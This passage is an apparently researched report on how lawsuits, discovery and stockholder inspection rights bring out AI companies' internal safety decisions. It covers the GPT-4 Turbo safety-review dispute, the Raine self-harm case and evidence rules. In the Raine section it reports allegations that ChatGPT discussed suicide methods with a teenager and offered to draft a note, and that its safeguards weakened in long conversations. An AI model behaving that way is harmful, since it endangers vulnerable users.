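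Two witnesses told the story under oath, but Sutskever was only repeating Murati. Every screenshot in that section of his memo came from her. He had never spoken to Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. The lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review. He said he had thought he knew when he wrote the memo but had since realized he did not, and that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

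Murati had firsthand knowledge of what Altman told her, and there may also be a written record of it. Windows Central, following The Wall Street Journal, described a screenshot, apparently from her Slack messages, in which Altman indicated that the lawyers did not think GPT-4 Turbo needed the review. She is a weaker witness on what Kwon believed. Her testimony shows that the two men's accounts differed but not what Kwon had advised, perhaps because a general counsel's view on whether a rule applies is normally privileged.

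Altman might have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon might have answered two slightly different questions. People could honestly disagree over whether a faster version of an existing model counts as a new one. Altman testified on May 12, but his account of this conversation is much harder to find in the coverage than Murati's.

If Murati is right, the rule survived because she asked a lawyer about it. Nobody had formally loosened it. An executive can get around a safety policy without changing its text by claiming that the lawyers have already approved an exception, and that claim may leave no document for a later plaintiff to request.

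### Why the jury heard about it

Gonzalez Rogers said the trial was not about the safety risks of AI. Musk's claims were about a charity's money and purpose, so the central documents concerned his donations, the founders' promises and the move to a for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers argued that no evidence showed Musk had restricted his gifts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

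Safety review mattered at trial mostly as evidence about Altman's honesty. Musk had no contract that settled the case, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive evidence after two weeks of testimony. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said in closing that the defendants could not win if the jury did not trust Altman. A false statement about a safety review supported that argument as well as any other false statement would, so Molo did not need to prove that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

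Sutskever's deposition shows the same emphasis. When Eddy went through his memo, his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, repeatedly objected that the details had little to do with the lawsuit. Eddy replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the events of November 2023 relevant. She was trying to show that Sutskever had not checked his accusations, and she put on record most of what outsiders know about the limits of the safety-board evidence by asking questions that a reporter's anonymous source rarely has to answer.

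The pretrial rulings moved the case further from the company's safety files. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, could help the jury without offering an opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. His testimony about the general risks of AI was relevant to whether the company had breached its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. The judge also excluded OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general on the restructuring. The memorandum provided that it had no effect on other cases, and nobody from the attorney general's office would testify about it. The judge did not want to admit one side's account of the negotiation when the other side could not cross-examine it.

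These were sensible rulings for a dispute about a charity. A user injured by GPT-4 Turbo would have asked for different documents, starting with the board's file on the model, the model's test results and the rule on which models the board had to review. Musk's lawyers may have received some of these in discovery, but they had little reason to spend trial time on them.

### What else the evidence shows about safety review

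Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman, also testified about that decision. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, one of the warning signs for the board was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had approved it. If both accounts are accurate, this is more serious than the GPT-4 Turbo case, because the public in India got the model before the review. But Microsoft released it, and it isn't clear who at OpenAI knew beforehand.

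Another dispute concerned Altman's statement to the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Both this dispute and Murati's are about whether a particular approval existed. A signed and dated approval form would have settled either one.

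Toner had made a broader complaint long before the trial, in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, and that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" when directors raised concerns (Fortune, 2024). Her complaint suggests that the board could not supervise safety decisions because it didn't hear of them in time, but it doesn't establish whether the company skipped any test before launching ChatGPT.

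OpenAI's lawyers got one useful concession on the subject from Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about the company's safety work. TechCrunch reported that she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI. Her concession helps answer Musk's portrayal of himself, but it hardly defends what OpenAI did in 2023.

### Control and money

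Most of the other evidence, including Brockman's 2017 journal, concerns who would run OpenAI and who would profit from it. AInauten's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists early emails and corporate papers, which show that Musk largely drafted the organization's mission and that Brockman and Sutskever were already worried about how much control he had. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely, and that Musk had wanted his control of the company to pass to his children after his death.

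In Sutskever's testimony, even Altman's firing looks largely like a fight over management, though people often describe it as a fight over safety. Sutskever's memo began by accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In the public part of the deposition, the lawyers went through sections on office rivalries, Altman's earlier departure from the startup investor Y Combinator and alleged retaliation against Murati. Only the section about the Deployment Safety Board clearly concerns a safety procedure. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He thought the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

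Sutskever also said that the directors discussed a merger the weekend after the firing, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, and by his account the talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. He said that when the remaining executives warned in a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner answered in effect that this could be consistent with the mission. Her remark is some evidence of how she understood the charity's purpose, but not of how OpenAI tested its models.

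In texts from those days, Altman asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad," and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange inspired many memes during the trial.

The witnesses had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Sutskever founded another, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI, whose value had risen since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. On Agnolucci's instructions, he refused to say what the stake was worth. He therefore had little financial reason to damage OpenAI, but he did have reason to defend his part in a firing that was reversed within days.

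### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used discovery against outsiders too. Its counterclaims accused Musk of a campaign to harm the company, which gave its lawyers grounds to ask who was helping him. In 2025 they sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, several of which had objected to the restructuring. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his house in August. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, also received one. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

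Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas as a reasonable way to ask who was paying for the opposition. This is partly fair, because a judge would have wanted to know if Musk had been secretly funding a group that presented itself as independent. But answering that question would take only a short reply and perhaps some bank records. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a California AI safety bill to defend itself against Musk.

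Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also uneasy and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin said Encode had refused to hand over its documents because Musk had no involvement in the group, and that OpenAI had not replied.

A person who receives a subpoena can object, as Encode did, and the sender must then decide whether to ask a judge to enforce it. But the recipient still has to find a lawyer, and the groups that read safety policies closely and notice when a company drops a test are often tiny. Former employees may also hesitate to talk to these groups if OpenAI could learn what they said. Discovery in this case gave the public Murati's testimony, but it also made some of the people who might have used that testimony more cautious.

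### How long it took

The Wall Street Journal reported the GPT-4 Turbo story on March 28, 2025, before any witness testified about it. The article, by Hagey, included the detail that the company's top lawyer contradicted Altman. The jury never saw it because Gonzalez Rogers excluded it as hearsay. The India release became public even earlier, in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, described it to The New York Times.

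| Date | Event | Time since GPT-4 Turbo's launch |
|---|---|---|
| November 6, 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo | none |
| November 17, 2023 | The board fires Altman | 11 days |
| March 28, 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports the safety-board episode | almost 17 months |
| November 2, 2025 | Sutskever's deposition is public by this date | almost 24 months |
| May 6, 2026 | The jury hears Murati's testimony | 30 months |

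Murati's testimony in the trial added few facts to what the Journal had reported thirteen months earlier. The 2025 reporting had already named her and described the screenshot, but in her deposition she said herself, under penalty of perjury, that she did not believe Altman had told the truth.

Parts of Sutskever's testimony became public months before the trial. His lawyer had marked the deposition highly confidential from the start, but Sun (2025) described it a month after he gave it, in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. The published transcript skips from page 132 to page 166 and later from page 169 to page 300.

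The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was unusually open once the trial began. Its *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. From May 4, the court also streamed live audio on YouTube, according to its *Musk v. Altman trial* notice, so the public could follow the testimony without going to Oakland.

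### The safety-board episode against the five tests

The record is moderately good as contemporaneous evidence. Sutskever finished his memo before Altman's firing, and the screenshots in it are older. But the memo and screenshots record a complaint about Altman. Nobody has produced a document from 2023 that explains why GPT-4 Turbo might have been exempt from review, and Murati gave her fullest account years later.

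The record is badly incomplete. The Deployment Safety Board must have had some file on the model if Murati sent it there, but the public has not seen that file, the board's rules or Kwon's advice. Sutskever wrote his memo to persuade the directors to act, and he had not spoken to the people who could have contradicted it, including Kwon; Diane Yoon, whom the memo placed at meetings between Murati and Altman; and Brad Lightcap, a colleague whose remarks he quoted secondhand. Asked why not, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to two other employees but didn't know whether they had.

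The evidence links Altman, Murati and Kwon to one conversation about one model. It is much less clear what decision the conversation was part of, because no public document shows who could exempt a model from review, or whether the board approved GPT-4 Turbo, attached conditions to it or asked for changes.

The memo survived partly by luck. Sutskever sent it to the directors by a kind of disappearing email because he feared a leak. If the only copy had disappeared as intended, Murati could still have testified, but without the screenshots her account would have been easier to dismiss as a faulty memory. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers did not have when they questioned him and which took a court order to get. They complained that his lawyers had withheld it, and Agnolucci replied that Musk's lawyers had known it existed and had never asked for it.

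The record came out too late to inform the events it describes. The directors had Sutskever's account within weeks and acted on it, but they reversed themselves within days, and employees and outsiders had to judge that reversal without seeing the memo. The cut-off dates for the three counts before the jury all fell before the autumn of 2023, so Murati's testimony had no bearing on the question that decided the case. Her testimony also came too late for anyone to ask OpenAI to hold back GPT-4 Turbo, which the company had long since replaced with newer models.

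## What the chatbot-harm lawsuits reveal about loosened safety rules

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a loosened safety policy much more directly than *Musk v. OpenAI*, where jurors heard about a safety review mainly because it bore on Sam Altman's honesty. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In October they amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had twice weakened ChatGPT's rules on self-harm, both times to keep users talking. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

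### Three versions of the self-harm rule

The wording of the rules was public before anyone sued. Human reviewers rated possible answers using OpenAI's written guidelines, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on their ratings. In February 2023, OpenAI published the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics alongside *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). The guidelines were dated July 2022, though OpenAI had updated them in December 2022, as Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’*. OpenAI published a first draft of the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, in May 2024 and a major revision in February 2025.

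The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, reproduces the 2022 passage. The May 2024 wording below comes from OpenAI (2024) and from OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), a copy of the same draft with its examples written out. The last column follows OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

| | July 2022 guidelines | May 2024 draft | February 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
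| Intended readers | Human reviewers | Researchers and data labelers | The models, and the public |
| Self-harm content | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | Never "encourage or enable" it | Never "encourage or enable" it, and tell users that help exists |
| Users in distress | No instruction in the passage on self-harm | Let them feel heard, point them to help, and "not change or quit the conversation" | Much the same in more detail, but "never change or quit the conversation" |
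| Can users override it? | Not stated | The ban, no; the advice on distress, yes | The ban, no; the advice on distress, yes |

All three versions ban helping with suicide. Both editions of the Model Spec include an example in which a user asks about suicide methods and the model must refuse. If ChatGPT discussed methods with Adam and offered to draft a suicide note, as his parents allege, it broke the rule in force when he died.

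Some of the wording did become looser. In 2022 reviewers had to reject content that merely depicted self-harm, but the later bans do not mention depiction. The instruction to stay in the conversation is harder to classify. It permits long exchanges about suicide that a refusal would have cut short, but OpenAI could reasonably describe it as a safety measure, since a person in crisis may give up on getting help if the first reply is a refusal. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI made it a violation to change the subject when a user admits to thinking about suicide.

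### The family's reading

The Raines allege that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. The passage they quote covers only requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, and a boy who writes that life feels meaningless isn't obviously asking for such content. OpenAI had published only part of its guidelines, so its reviewers may have had separate instructions for users in distress.

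According to the family, in May 2024 staying in the conversation became the main instruction and the ban on encouraging self-harm came second. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the two contradictory in an interview for *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025). In the draft itself, however, the ban ranks higher because it is a rule that users cannot override, while the instruction to stay is a default that comes with a reminder of the ban.

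Edelson may still be right about the practical effect. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the family sued, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A model might correctly offer a crisis line at first and, many messages later, give an answer its training should have prevented. If so, telling the model never to leave a conversation about suicide was risky, even though the rules were consistent on paper.

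The family's weakest textual argument concerns OpenAI's February 2025 rules. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary by the family's lawyers, accuses OpenAI of downgrading its self-harm ban to an instruction to "take care in risky situations". OpenAI did put self-harm under a heading about risky situations and left it off a list of disallowed content. But the ban remains in the rules, at a level of authority that neither users nor outside developers can override. The complaint acknowledges this and alleges that OpenAI knew the ban didn't work.

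The complaint also mixes up the versions at one point. It blames the hurried launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 for rules that stopped ChatGPT from asking users what they intended, but such a rule appears in the February 2025 revision, in a section on illicit behavior. In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was very unclear.

To connect the February change to Adam's death, the family points to his use of ChatGPT. According to *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January, 1.6 percent of them containing self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, and the share was 17 percent. The increase could reflect his worsening state as much as any new rule, and it doesn't show that the model he was using had changed. OpenAI wrote in the February revision that its public models did "not yet fully reflect" the document. In the May 2024 draft, it had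 said it was not yet using the Model Spec in that form, although parts came from earlier training instructions. The published text could therefore change well before or well after the product did.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to act (Carrier Management, 2025). A statement for the family, quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, again brought up the two changes to the Model Spec.

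OpenAI's best answer on the rule changes may be its statement in *Helping people when they need it most* that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive, empathetic language. If that is correct, ChatGPT had stopped relying on flat refusals more than a year before the Model Spec appeared, and the family has the wrong date for the change.

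That would help OpenAI in court, but it would also mean that the self-harm passage in the guidelines OpenAI published in February 2023 was out of date almost immediately, or at best incomplete. Outsiders would have had no way to notice the real change. OpenAI made this claim only after Adam's death, when it had an obvious interest in dating the change early. The training instructions it gave reviewers in 2023 would show whether the claim is true.

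### The missing reasons

Discovery in *Raine* would mainly help show why OpenAI changed its rules, since it is hardly necessary for learning what the rules were. The family would want the drafts of the mental-health passage, with the names of those who wrote them and the comments on them, and any advice from psychiatrists. They would also want the tests OpenAI ran on long conversations before it told the model not to leave a conversation, and the messages of anyone who objected.

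OpenAI's public explanations are too general to replace its internal documents. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presents that year's revision as a response to outside feedback and the company's own research, and as a commitment to customization and intellectual freedom with guardrails still in place. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the document has evolved as OpenAI has learned more about its users. These statements are consistent with either a careful decision to treat suicidal people more humanely or a decision to keep them online longer.

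No internal document explaining the self-harm changes appears to have become public. When the family amended their complaint, they did not know who had made the decisions, so they sued up to ten current or former employees as "John Doe" defendants and promised to add the names once they learned them. They allege that these people either overruled advice to delay GPT-4o or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. They also allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", which is how plaintiffs plead something they suspect but cannot yet prove.

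The family's account of the GPT-4o launch relies heavily on press reports and former employees. The family alleges that Altman moved the launch forward to May 13, 2024, to beat a Google event by a day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that the people who wrote the self-harm passage were in a hurry or cared about engagement, because a company can rush a launch and still write a particular rule with care.

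The family's most specific evidence about testing comes from new safety results for GPT-4o that OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent when they held a conversation. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it. That is plausible, though a company can run tests that it never publishes. Dated test logs would show which tests OpenAI ran before the release and when it learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations.

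These gaps matter more now that the family has changed its legal theory. Their original suit accused OpenAI of reckless indifference, and the amended one accuses it of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. They now have to prove, as Ostrovsky explains, that OpenAI knew of the danger and disregarded it, and the published rules can't show what anyone knew.

### What discovery costs the family

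OpenAI can demand documents too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a full list of the people who attended Adam's memorial, as Ostrovsky recounts. OpenAI could say it was looking for witnesses, because when parents claim that a product caused their son's death, his health, friendships and home life become relevant to what else might have caused it. But the company could have asked instead for the names of people who knew about his state of mind. A list of mourners would include many who did not, and would let OpenAI's lawyers contact them all.

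OpenAI later promised "care, transparency, and respect" in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company filed Adam's full chat transcripts under seal but said its response included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. Sealing spares the family some publicity, but they still have to face questions about those facts. A parent might reasonably decide that obtaining an internal memo isn't worth answering those questions, in which case the memo stays inside the company.

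### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. On November 14, 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs or families asked California's courts to coordinate eight suits against OpenAI. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Four more suits joined before the hearing. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026).

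The twelve original cases came from four counties:

- From Los Angeles, *Fox*, *Shamblin*, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Gray*.
- From San Francisco, *Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Irwin*, *Raine* and *First County Bank*.
- From San Diego, *DeCruise*.
- From Alameda, *Jacquez*.

The lawyers had listed a thirteenth case, *Knowlton*, but Murphy had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it, so he left it for the judge who would take over the proceeding.

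Coordinating the eight cases before one judge could improve the record. The petitioners said the cases involved the same product, and even the same version of it, and they expected to seek terabytes of data and question many company witnesses. The plaintiffs could all use one set of requests about the May 2024 change, share the cost, and compare what they receive. The judge would also see any pattern in what OpenAI withheld, whereas judges in four counties might each see only a single dispute.

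The immediate effect was delay, because Murphy stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank had opposed it. Murphy's order doesn't give their reasons, but the Raines had sued months before the others and had the most to lose by waiting. During the stay, the two sides still had to discuss existing discovery disagreements in good faith, but neither could file a discovery motion. A family that thought OpenAI was holding back documents therefore could not ask a judge to order the company to produce them. Murphy also paused challenges to the complaints. His order does not rule on whether the claims are valid or set a trial date.

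OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* mentioned the coordination alongside news of further safeguards. Internal documents will probably remain under a protective order until the families can use them in a motion or at trial. The families could also settle, as Megan Garcia did with Character Technologies.

### The state suits against OpenAI

The state suits concern broader decisions than the wording of one rule. Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings raises questions about who received those warnings, what they recommended and who decided to release the models anyway. Eight more states sued on October 14 over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and Texas has brought its own suit. Claims about those effects would probably make OpenAI's choices about the model's personality relevant, including how agreeable it should be, how much it should remember about a user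 and how it should treat minors.

A state would have trouble calling the Model Spec changes deceptive, since OpenAI published them. OpenAI's public assurances are a better target. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that it cares more about being helpful than about clicks or time spent. If internal targets or launch memos from 2024 rewarded time spent, a state could use them to argue that those statements were deceptive. If they didn't, they would badly weaken the Raines' theory about why the rules changed.

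### Meta's internal messages about chatbots for minors

Discovery did bring out such papers in New Mexico's suit against Meta. The state sued in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. A filing made public in late January 2026, shortly before the trial, quoted messages among Meta's employees about its AI companions, chatbots that users can treat as friends or romantic partners.

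In January 2024 Meta's head of child-safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic companions that posed as minors, and the company's head of global safety agreed. According to notes from a meeting that February, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believed the rules should be less restrictive than staff had proposed. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers on the AI team had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

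New Mexico argued that Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to give a false picture. The accusation has some merit, because the state's filing included nothing that Zuckerberg had written himself. According to other messages, he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance.

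These messages from the lawsuit still provide details that remain unknown in *Raine*. They are dated, show who objected and to what, and attribute the decision to a particular person, though only secondhand. They are also more informative than the best-known leak on the subject, because they include some of the argument over safeguards and not just a rule. In August 2025, Reuters published the leaked material, parts of an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

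New Mexico sued before Meta's staff wrote these messages, so Meta probably already had a duty to preserve them, an advantage the Raines lack. Even so, the public waited about two years to read the messages.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. Meta said it would appeal. The case was mostly about Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict is little evidence of what jurors thought of the chatbot messages. Meta's August 2026 settlement with states will make more of its files public only if the terms require it, as Minnesota's settlement with the cigarette companies did.

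### How a rule change works as evidence

Companies often tighten their rules after someone is hurt. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced undesirable answers by 65 to 80 percent. The company later described special protections for users under 18 in *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. A juror might take these changes as an admission that the earlier model was unsafe.

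Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. The rule exists partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix a dangerous product. The plaintiff can use the step for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a safer design was possible if the company disputes it.

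California's version, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, is narrower and bars evidence of later improvements only as proof of negligence or other culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured in a crash blamed his vehicle's aluminum gearbox, which the manufacturer switched to a stronger metal after the accident. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because section 1151 does not apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a mass manufacturer would leave a defect in place, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, to keep one plaintiff from mentioning the repair.

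The Raines have pleaded both strict liability and negligence in state court. Under *Ault*, they could show jurors the October 2025 improvements as evidence that the earlier design was defective, though the judge could tell the jury to disregard that evidence when deciding negligence. They would still have to persuade jurors that OpenAI could have made the improvements before April 2025. A family suing in federal court normally could not use the improvements to prove either claim.

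Neither rule protects an earlier loosening, because both cover only steps that a company takes after the injury and that would have made it less likely. OpenAI made both Model Spec changes before Adam died, so the rules don't exclude evidence of them, even if OpenAI persuades the judge that the changes made ChatGPT safer. The judge could still exclude that evidence for other reasons, such as irrelevance or unfair prejudice. The family would still have to prove that a change reached the model Adam used and contributed to his death.

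The same safety change can come before the injury in one case and after it in another. The October 2025 safeguards came after Adam's death, but they would predate an injury that December. If OpenAI had relaxed them in November, section 1151 would not prevent the person injured in December from offering that change as evidence. In a proceeding that covers many injuries on different dates, the judge may have to sort the same documents differently for each trial.

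These rules also govern only what the jury sees, so a company usually can't withhold documents about a later improvement just because they would be inadmissible at trial. Such documents can be very useful, since an employee proposing a stricter rule will normally explain what was wrong with the old one. Many federal courts also let jurors see the investigation that led to an improvement, even when they exclude evidence of the improvement itself.

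Treating a loosened safety rule as evidence could discourage companies from writing strict rules, since a company that never had a strict rule has no loosening to explain. California juries may also consider a company's breach of its own safety rules when deciding whether it was careless, so a cautious lawyer might advise writing vague rules from the start. But a company with a good reason for loosening a rule benefits from having written the reason down, though it may not always be able to use that record in court. OpenAI, unlike the Raines, would need an exception to the hearsay rule, such as the one for routine business records, to offer its own memo as proof that the new rule was safe.

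## Board minutes and stockholders' right to inspect them

A stockholder can sometimes read a company's board papers without suing over an injury. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right, called books-and-records inspection, to see certain company records for a proper purpose. OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic PBC, the corporations behind ChatGPT and Claude, are both Delaware corporations, so their stockholders have this right. The right mainly covers records of what the directors saw and did, and is much less useful for decisions that managers made on their own.

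### How an inspection works

A stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath, stating which records she wants to see and why. She needs no minimum number of shares. If she holds her shares through a broker, she must attach proof that she owns them. If the company refuses or doesn't answer within five business days, she can ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to order the inspection.

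A stockholder's purpose in inspecting records must be reasonably related to her interest as a stockholder, which can be a problem for campaigners. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury bought shares in Honeywell because he wanted it to stop making bombs for the Vietnam War, and he asked for its stockholder list and its records on weapons. In *Pillsbury v. Honeywell* (1971), the Minnesota Supreme Court turned him down because he cared about the war and not about his investment. It suggested that an investor worried about the bombs' effect on the share price might have succeeded. Someone who buys one share in an AI company to expose a safety decision is likely to face the same objection.

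Most demands that lead to lawsuits concern suspected wrongdoing. The stockholder must show a "credible basis" for the suspicion, as Delaware judges call it. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) partly blames this low threshold for a large number of burdensome demands. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020), pension funds wanted to know whether a drug distributor's directors had ignored suspicious opioid orders. Government investigations and lawsuits against the company were enough to meet the threshold. Judges had sometimes refused an inspection when the stockholder's only aim was a lawsuit that faced an insurmountable obstacle, according to Morris James. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the funds did not have to show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a winning claim.

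Disagreeing with a board's decision does not by itself entitle a stockholder to inspect company records. In 2023 the Court of Chancery rejected a demand from a Disney stockholder who objected to the company's public opposition to a Florida law on teaching about sexual orientation. He had shown only that the directors made a business choice he disliked. A stockholder who thinks an AI company was wrong to loosen its safety policy would face the same problem unless she could point to something improper, such as a broken law or a misleading public statement.

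The records a stockholder receives normally stay private. The company can restrict how she uses and shares them, and it can black out passages unrelated to her purpose. It can also insist that any complaint she later files be treated as including everything it gave her. A judge deciding whether to dismiss the suit can then read all the minutes, not only the sentence she quoted. Outsiders usually learn what the records contain when a stockholder quotes them in a complaint. They may never learn of her request if she finds nothing wrong or the company persuades her to drop the matter.

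### Directors' duty to watch central risks

Stockholders often use these records to bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The claim most relevant to safety comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. He also wrote that this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

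The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they made no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness is not enough. Judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the danger in subprime mortgages, because taking financial risks is a bank's business.

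To survive a motion to dismiss, a stockholder needs facts about what directors did not do. She has to find them before discovery, and the obvious place to look is the board minutes.

### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held. The directors' duty therefore did not depend on a stock-market listing. Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected the company's records and then sued its directors and executives.

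The stockholder's complaint listed what he had not found at Blue Bell. The company had no board committee for food safety, according to the Corporate Governance Advisor (2019), and he alleged that it also had no procedure for telling the directors about safety problems. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), tests in April 2014 had found listeria, but the minutes of that month's board meeting did not mention it and recorded only that "plant operations were discussed briefly."

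The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had food-safety programs and that government inspectors visited its plants. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that programs run by managers did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor ice cream safety, the company's central legal obligation. At the dismissal stage, he had to draw reasonable inferences in Marchand's favor. Because the minutes recorded no board discussion of safety, he inferred that none had taken place.

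That inference could be wrong, because a director might have asked about listeria without the secretary recording it. But the company controls its minutes, and a stockholder cannot question the directors before suing, so it seems fair to make the company explain the gap.

A trial could test the explanation, but Marchand's case has moved slowly. *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod* (Montgomery, 2020) reported that in July 2020 the Court of Chancery approved a settlement of more than $60 million in a related suit over the controlling partner's liability. More than five years later, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook ruled that the settlement had not ended Marchand's claims, which his estate now pursues. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reported that the trial was set for the end of February 2026, eleven years after the outbreak.

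### Boeing's directors and the 737 Max

Boeing gave its stockholders more than 630,000 pages in response to their inspection demands after two 737 Max airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. None of the board's committees had specific responsibility for aircraft safety. The directors set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers decided when to tell them about it. The board first formally discussed the October crash more than three weeks later, on an optional conference call.

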